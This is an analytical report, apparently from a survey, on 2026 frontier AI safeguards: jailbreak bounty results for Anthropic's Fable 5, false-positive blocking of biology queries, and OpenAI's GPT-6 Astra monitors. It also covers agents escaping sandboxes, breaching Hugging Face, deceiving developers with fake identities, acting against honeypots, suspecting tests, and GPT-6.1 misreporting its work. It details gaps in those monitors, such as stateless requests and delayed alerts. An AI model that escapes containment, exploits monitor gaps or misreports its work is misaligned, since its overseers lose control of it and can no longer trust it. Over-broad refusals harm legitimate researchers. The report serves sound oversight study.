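| UK AISI | Final safeguards of Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak and about five more seeking a universal one | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
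| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | Completed no task, but found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Final safeguards of Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No help with any harmful request |

The launch announcement cited more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing as evidence for Fable 5's classifiers, but the system card shows that most of this testing targeted Opus 4.8. The two models used the same second-stage classifier but different probes, so the results apply only partly to Fable 5.

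Bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or go back after a block, but real attackers would try both. The 2,000 failures on Fable 5 also do not rule out rare successes. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.15% chance of working, all 2,000 would still fail about one time in twenty. At that success rate, an attacker who made 10,000 automated attempts would succeed about 15 times.

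UK AISI's result deserves the most weight because its experts attacked the final safeguards and made progress within days. AISI cautioned that its results were interim. It also said that the time it took does not measure how strong Fable 5 is compared with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model, much as it had been with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

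Anthropic also tested how often the classifiers flag undisguised attacks. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so a model can do much of the work before it is blocked. The early steps may be harmless, but an attacker could try to split a task so that each conversation ends before the pattern becomes clear. The 30-day data retention is partly a response to such attacks.

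All of these tests concern cybersecurity. The system card's robustness chapter includes no equivalent tests of the new biology classifiers, and Anthropic left a full review of those safeguards to a later Risk Report.

### False alarms and complaints

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5 involved a fallback, but that average is a poor guide to what biologists experienced. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

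pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. The complaint had some force, since Anthropic was advertising the model's scientific skill while sending most scientific questions in these fields to an older model. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, while still judging Fable 5 the best model available.

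The system card reports much lower rates of wrongful refusal, at 0.01% of harmless prompts through the programming interface and 0.49% in Anthropic's app. The prompts cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage rules, and the test counts only requests that got no proper answer. A harmless question that Opus 4.8 answers instead may not count as a refusal, so these rates do not measure how often people lose access to the model they chose.

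Anthropic explained that narrower classifiers would have taken weeks or months longer, and that people outside biology should not have to wait. This is a reasonable trade for a programmer or an accountant, but the burden falls mainly on the researchers Anthropic most wants to help.

### The suspension in June

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, access to either model. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the directive came from the Department of Commerce and that the stated grounds were national security.

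According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow one. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new model. Most of what is public about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which was disputing the order.

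Anthropic's description of the jailbreak changed between its two statements. On 12 June it said that a demonstration had identified a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributed the finding to researchers at Amazon and added that, in one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is closer to the help the safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic said that the weaker models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

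If that comparison is right, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its June statement, Anthropic also claimed that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is hard to reconcile with the system card published three days earlier, which reports that Trajectory Labs got past similar safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw and that UK AISI obtained several steps of malicious activity. Anthropic could answer that both were controlled tests and that Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8, but the tests still showed that a skilled attacker could get more than harmless answers.

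Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

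Accounts differ on how long the standoff lasted. The controls were in place for 18 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for 19, the number McCann gives. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, while the newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* gives three weeks. Bove describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

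### Voluntary testing before release

An executive order of 2 June, a week before the launch, set out a US approach to the security of advanced AI. When access returned, Anthropic made commitments that build on the order. Before broadly releasing any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both. It will also provide technical staff and computing power to help them, tell agencies about significant jailbreaks, and share the fixes for testing.

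These commitments do not require Anthropic to wait for the government's approval. They also might not have prevented the June dispute, because Anthropic had already worked with the US government on attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The two sides had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn.

Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. A jailbreak's score would also fall as rivals release stronger models, even though it gives an attacker the same help as before. The companies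 drafting the scale would use it to judge weaknesses in their own products.

Anthropic said it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process. In June, the government could stop a released model without publishing its evidence, while the testing that could have settled the matter before release remained voluntary.

### Narrower blocks from August to November

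On 7 August Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier with more detailed rules about what is harmless. In its tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could now get help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous research, but it did not give a miss rate.

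Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again as one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, but not to write exploits for them. Finding flaws was the main thing achieved by the jailbreak in the Amazon report, and the government had suspended the previous model over that jailbreak less than three months earlier.

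The new line between finding flaws and exploiting them makes sense for defenders, who need to know about a flaw to fix it. It protects less well against an attacker who finds a flaw with Fable 5.1 and then exploits it with other tools or their own skill.

Anthropic also set up an access programme for biologists with the US government, which the vendor IntuitionLabs described as invitation-only. To address objections to the 30-day retention rule, Anthropic announced a system that runs its safety monitoring on data stored under the customer's control. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without any data retention.

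Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave it expanded biological safeguards. The scores that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists for Opus 5.5 without safeguards show why it added this protection. Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, and scored 82.6% on a protein design task, compared with 79.1%. On both tests, a model from the ordinary product line had outperformed a three-week-old model that Anthropic offered only to vetted customers. Security teams must now apply for the advanced cybersecurity abilities of Opus 5.5 too.

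This progress also complicates the fallback, which protects people only if the substitute model is clearly weaker in the blocked subject. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November with Mythos 5.2, still redirects cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). As Anthropic's other models improve, it must either let blocked users fall further behind the current standard or accept a more dangerous substitute.

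In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. It still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Confirming that would require knowing what share of harmful requests each version catches, which the drop in blocks doesn't show.

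Access to the less restricted version has also widened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Because the product limits what customers can ask for, more defenders can benefit from the model without each getting a hacking tool they can use freely.

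Anthropic also tested whether the model would go beyond its task, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Most tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security also reported that the 5.2 models' outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, so some of the drop may be a response to the test.

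Anthropic again judged that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. Without a figure fixed in advance, each new model can look like a small step from the last. In the latest team exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He objected more strongly to Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not reach its threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though that estimate concerned a newer internal model.

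## GPT-6 Astra: safeguards for a model rated Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reserved the most dangerous abilities for vetted users. It also added a monitor to the public service to look for harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might do so even when no customer asks it to.

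### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine that Anthropic had used to check Fable 5's classifiers. OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated the score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different, published one. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on it was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI rated only High.

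OpenAI's specialists then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The specialists supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official version's defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

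Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so the rating depended heavily on what OpenAI's own specialists had seen.

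A later test supports the Critical rating. UK AISI built a hardened network for a fictional research company without planting any route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over its target part of the network in every completed run, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. An error in the router's settings also gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended.

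### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was developing it at the time and changed how it trained and tested the model.

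OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first steps. The company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

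OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any code that a model writes. It also separated risky work from the internet more thoroughly, so that one compromised service should not be enough to provide internet access. For Astra, it encrypted the saved copies of the model and required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use.

OpenAI previously monitored only the internal work it considered most dangerous. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and, from 7 August, to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which also read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work.

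OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. If the system detects a possible breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour even if OpenAI met both targets. Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser attack, but an hour could be long enough to use an attack it had already developed.

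OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It bases this on retrospective tests but gives no details of how it ran them. If the claim is correct, OpenAI had working safeguards but had not applied them where they were needed. Anthropic's classifiers had a similar gap on its contractor platforms. However, developers often switch off protections against misuse to measure what a model can do. Isolation and monitoring must then contain the model by themselves, so strong safeguards on public products are little evidence that future tests will be safe.

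### Refusals and a stricter setting for risky accounts

OpenAI designed Astra's cyber safeguards to prevent harm on the scale of a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, or an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. The company assumes that an attacker may split the work into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions and accounts, or take over a trusted user's account.

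The model's refusals are the first safeguard. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and, through simulated tasks, to act safely as well as answer safely. Training on actions matters in cybersecurity because an agent can do damage regardless of what it tells the user.

The model's standard setting allows many tasks that are useful to both attackers and defenders. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, it can switch on a stricter setting in which the model refuses most of these tasks and OpenAI's monitors examine more of the account's activity together. This spares most customers the extra refusals, but only helps if OpenAI identifies the risky accounts. An attacker with a new account and no suspicious history would presumably begin with the standard setting.

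### Classifiers that can pause an answer

The next layer uses classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. OpenAI first used such classifiers with GPT-5.6, and they resemble the probe in Anthropic's rebuilt system. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

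The pause prevents the user from reading a dangerous answer while a slower check is still running, and a false alarm only delays the answer. OpenAI applies this system only to higher-risk uses. OpenAI must retrain and tune the classifiers for each model because the patterns differ between models, so good performance on one model doesn't guarantee good performance on the next.

### The misuse monitor and account enforcement

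All conversations also pass through a two-tier misuse monitor, which OpenAI developed from the one it introduced with ChatGPT agent in 2025. The monitor now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. A topic classifier, aided by activation classifiers, selects which conversations to send to a reasoning model.

The monitor blocks some help that the model's training allows. In cybersecurity, for example, people outside the trusted access programme cannot use Astra to search for flaws on a large scale or develop attacks that chain several flaws together. In biology, the monitor restricts work such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

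OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on difficult examples from real traffic, past investigations and synthetic conversations, and found that it performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so each harmful answer the monitor misses is likely to be more useful to an attacker, and the monitor would have to improve to keep the risk the same.

When an account triggers enough warnings, such as repeated attempts to build exploit chains, OpenAI reviews it automatically and sometimes has a person examine it. The company can add monitoring, apply the stricter setting, withdraw advanced abilities, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account.

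Enforcement is harder when a business builds its own product on OpenAI's API, since thousands of people may share one account. The business can attach an identifier for each person to its requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the others. OpenAI describes this as optional. It also concedes that account enforcement is imprecise and may affect legitimate defenders.

### Daybreak and the cost to defenders

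Defenders who need more than the public version provides can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI also calls Daybreak access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a setting with fewer refusals for authorised defensive work.

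Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and apply for themselves. Individual members must turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, or they get only standard access. OpenAI also restricts access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk. Unlike Google's Fairwind, the programme lets individuals apply, which gives a volunteer who maintains important software a clearer route to access and also gives OpenAI more identities to check.

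In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed far more defensive security tasks with Daybreak Blue than without it. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a limited attack that shows a flaw is real, before deciding how urgently to repair it. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. On tasks that simulate an authorised attack on a network, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The Daybreak Blue version completed every task that involved finding, analysing and repairing flaws.

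These figures show that the public safeguards prevent useful work, since a security researcher without trusted access can use Astra for almost none of the exploit tasks it can do. A Daybreak account would be valuable to a criminal because Astra completes about 38 times as many of these tasks with one. Protection against misuse by someone with such an account depends much more on identity checks, account security and monitoring than on the model's refusals.

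OpenAI still blocks some work under Daybreak Blue. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber requests, which includes work outside the programme's purpose. The company has a commercial reason to loosen the limits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

### Misalignment monitoring and its gaps

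OpenAI's misalignment monitor checks whether the model is doing something the customer did not ask for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere, whereas the protections described so far mainly concern what customers ask for. It reads the model's chain of thought, its actions and the rest of the conversation. OpenAI based the monitor on the system it uses internally and applies it to ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex, and the Responses API, one of its interfaces for developers.

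If the monitor finds a potentially serious problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. In some products the user then sees an explanation, reviews what the agent did and decides whether to resume. The monitor keeps running if they do. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

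OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, says that the monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools. According to the system card, however, OpenAI does not apply the monitor in its Chat Completions API, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. The monitor would therefore have no reasoning to read alongside the model's actions, but the model might still take a harmful action with a tool.

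Stateless requests through the Responses API create another gap because they carry no identifier linking them to earlier requests in the same task. OpenAI can check each request individually and send an alert, but it cannot assemble the whole sequence or automatically pause the task. An agent that gathers a password in one request and uses it in another could therefore look less suspicious than it would in a single conversation.

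The monitor can also act too late. It reviews the agent's actions while the agent keeps working, and does not approve each step in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, and that it may miss some altogether. For example, pausing an agent cannot recover a confidential file it has already sent. Checking irreversible actions before the agent takes them gives better protection, but makes the agent slower.

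OpenAI also found that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says monitoring cannot replace a model that behaves well, and it wants future models to be aligned well enough that the monitor never has to intervene.

### Jailbreak tests of the model alone

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the safeguards around the model switched off. Each result below is the share of prompts for which a model withheld unsafe help.

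| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe risk | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores do not mean that it answered 90% of dangerous biology questions from ordinary users. A newer model would probably score better on these prompts even if it had improved only a little.

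Astra's own scores are still informative because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create Astra's training data. Astra therefore could not have done this well just by memorising attacks. But its lowest score was in cybersecurity, the field in which it is most dangerous, where about one jailbreak in twelve got past the model (95% confidence interval: roughly one in eighteen to one in nine).

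Astra also did slightly worse than its predecessor on one test with less artificial prompts. OpenAI scores each response from 0 (clearly prohibited) to 1 (safe). The average fell from 0.983 to 0.970 on cybersecurity conversations drawn from real use, but rose from 0.985 to 0.997 on simulated tasks modelled on real activity. The improvement against jailbreaks was therefore much larger than either change on these more typical requests.

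In another test, OpenAI used adaptive attackers and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt within a set budget. This scoring is more realistic because an attacker can fail many times and needs only one success. Astra did better than earlier models.

### How red-teamers could both find and miss jailbreaks

OpenAI also attacked the model with its other safeguards switched on. One part of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of about 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or 1,000 chips running for just over eight days. This figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the programs attacking it, so the total was larger.

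In these tests, known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits. But when OpenAI searched for new kinds of jailbreak, it found some that made Astra help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and continued testing. It did not say how many it found or how much Astra helped.

Four private red-teaming firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This does not contradict the internal results, for three possible reasons.

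OpenAI's own testers could read the model's chain of thought and the company's confidential policies, so they knew why an attack had failed and what to change. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which is more than a real attacker would know but less useful than reading the model's reasoning.

The number of attempts also affects whether testers find a jailbreak. OpenAI did not publish how many attempts either group made, so the figures here are hypothetical. If one attempt in 10,000 would reveal a new jailbreak, a team that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of finding one, while a team that makes 100,000 is almost certain to. Both teams could be competent and report accurately, yet reach opposite results.

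The firms' jailbreaks also had to unlock material that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI then checked how much each jailbreak reduced the model's ability to do the work. OpenAI said that the jailbreaks it found internally gave help with exploits, but did not say whether they met the same standard. It may also have fixed them before the firms began, but the card gives no dates to confirm this.

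The four firms' result is therefore evidence that experienced outsiders, with more help than an ordinary customer gets, could not easily find a serious jailbreak in Astra. It is not evidence that Astra had none. The internal discoveries are stronger evidence about whether jailbreaks exist, and OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some universal ones.

### SecureBio's test of the biology safeguards

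SecureBio tested whether Astra's safeguards refused requests that the organisation considered harmful while allowing harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%.

The share of harmful requests answered fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's own test of the model without its other safeguards found a smaller rise in unnecessary biology refusals, from 1.1% to 2.2%. By either measure, Astra's extra safety in biology came partly from refusing more legitimate questions, which are far more common than harmful ones.

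Astra's refusal rate of 82.9% in SecureBio's test is lower than its 98.2% on severe biology jailbreaks, but the two tests used different prompts. OpenAI chose its prompts according to its own policies, while SecureBio decided for itself what a model should refuse and may have included requests that OpenAI permits. When testing GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had also noted that answers to such requests vary a lot in how dangerous they are. The 17.1% of requests that Astra did not refuse is therefore not an estimate of how often it gives serious help with weapons.

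### Why the layers need different weaknesses

Adding layers reduces risk much more if they make different mistakes. Suppose 5% of an attacker's attempts get past the model's refusals, and the monitor misses 10% of those. Only 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of all attempts succeed. That looks small, but over 200 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

Now suppose that the same disguises tend to fool both the model and the monitor, so the monitor misses half of the attempts that get past the model. The success rate rises to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

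1 − 0.975^200 ≈ 99.4%

Even if the monitor catches 90% of harmful content in an ordinary test, it may catch a smaller share of the attacks that have already fooled the model. Those are the attacks it needs to stop, and they are not a typical sample. A developer that multiplies the average miss rates of its layers may therefore underestimate the risk.

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. Activation classifiers may also help because they use the model's internal activations, so wording that gets past a text classifier does not necessarily get past them. But all the layers rely on OpenAI's view of what counts as dangerous, so if its policies omit a kind of attack, every layer may miss it.

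Account bans limit the number of attempts. If OpenAI closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10% in the first case and 40% in the second. An attacker who can open ten accounts can still make all 200 attempts, so identity checks and the detection of returning users matter. OpenAI depends on finding and fixing jailbreaks that work reliably, and says a team is available around the clock to do so.

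### OpenAI's tests of unauthorised actions

OpenAI designed one alignment test in response to the Hugging Face incident. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a honeypot (a tempting but unauthorised target) planted in the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs.

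OpenAI said it had not built training exercises to match this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra had learned a more general restraint. But the test used only two planted services, and OpenAI warned against assuming that Astra would respect every boundary. In another test, Astra tried to get around ordinary warnings and access restrictions in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

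The company also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to see what each model would do next. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. Flagged responses were rare, but at Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 of them.

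These comparisons depend on the models behaving naturally, but Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This would not remove tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

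### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

UK AISI found that Astra behaved worse when given difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks by Astra, which reach people by compromising software they rely on.

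The published rates differ. The system card of 3 September reports 60 cases in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and 2 in 500 (0.4%) when the instructions more explicitly prohibited internet use. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September. Help Net Security's report on that account put Astra's rate of completed attacks at 29.2%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

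A rate of 29.2% cannot come from the 60 cases in 499 runs. AISI may have run more tests after OpenAI finished the card, or changed the test or the way it counted attacks, but neither the card nor the news report explains the difference. The card's two results are best used as evidence that clear instructions prevented nearly all of the attacks, and the later figures are best used to compare the three models.

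That comparison complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase could come from ability, since a weaker model may try an attack and fail to complete it. But AISI also found that Astra took a range of unauthorised actions more often than the older models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra can behave better than older models in OpenAI's honeypot test and worse in AISI's because the tests present different opportunities to misbehave.

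Astra often seemed to recognise that it might be going too far. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, which the older OpenAI models never did, according to Help Net Security. In 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, sometimes even though it had identified them as automated in its reasoning.

AISI's main caveat is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be harmed, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. However, models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could still attack real systems.

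Real incidents support this concern. In one of its own cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. In late September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and obtained non-public files. Help Net Security, which reported the incident, did not name the model.

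AISI tested Astra with its cyber classifiers off, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version would complete such an attack. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour. The result applies more directly to capability tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face incident, in which a developer deliberately removes those safeguards. AISI said that sandboxes and monitoring may also be needed, but warned that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

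## GPT-6.2 Astra: what outside testers found before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026 and to build it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the plan, citing the model's own conduct rather than potential misuse by users. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, GPT-6.1 fell short in staying within what the user had authorised and in truthfully reporting what it had done.

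The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off behind the problem. GPT-6.1 had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before the job is finished. But a model that learns to get past obstacles may also get past those put there on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the balance was still difficult to find.

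OpenAI kept the underlying base model. It planned to find the cause of the regression and reward later GPT-6 models for the right behaviour during training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It also continued to sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation. The next version of Sol has the same prices, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

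thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised OpenAI for announcing the decision openly, but noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had presented it as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a risk. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if OpenAI had withheld a model that customers wanted.

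### Evidence at each stage

OpenAI says it now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this slows its releases. In a post the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees and customers give the model access to files and networks, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

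OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break out of their environments or contact agents they should be cut off from. On 20 September, a model in training got around the network restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

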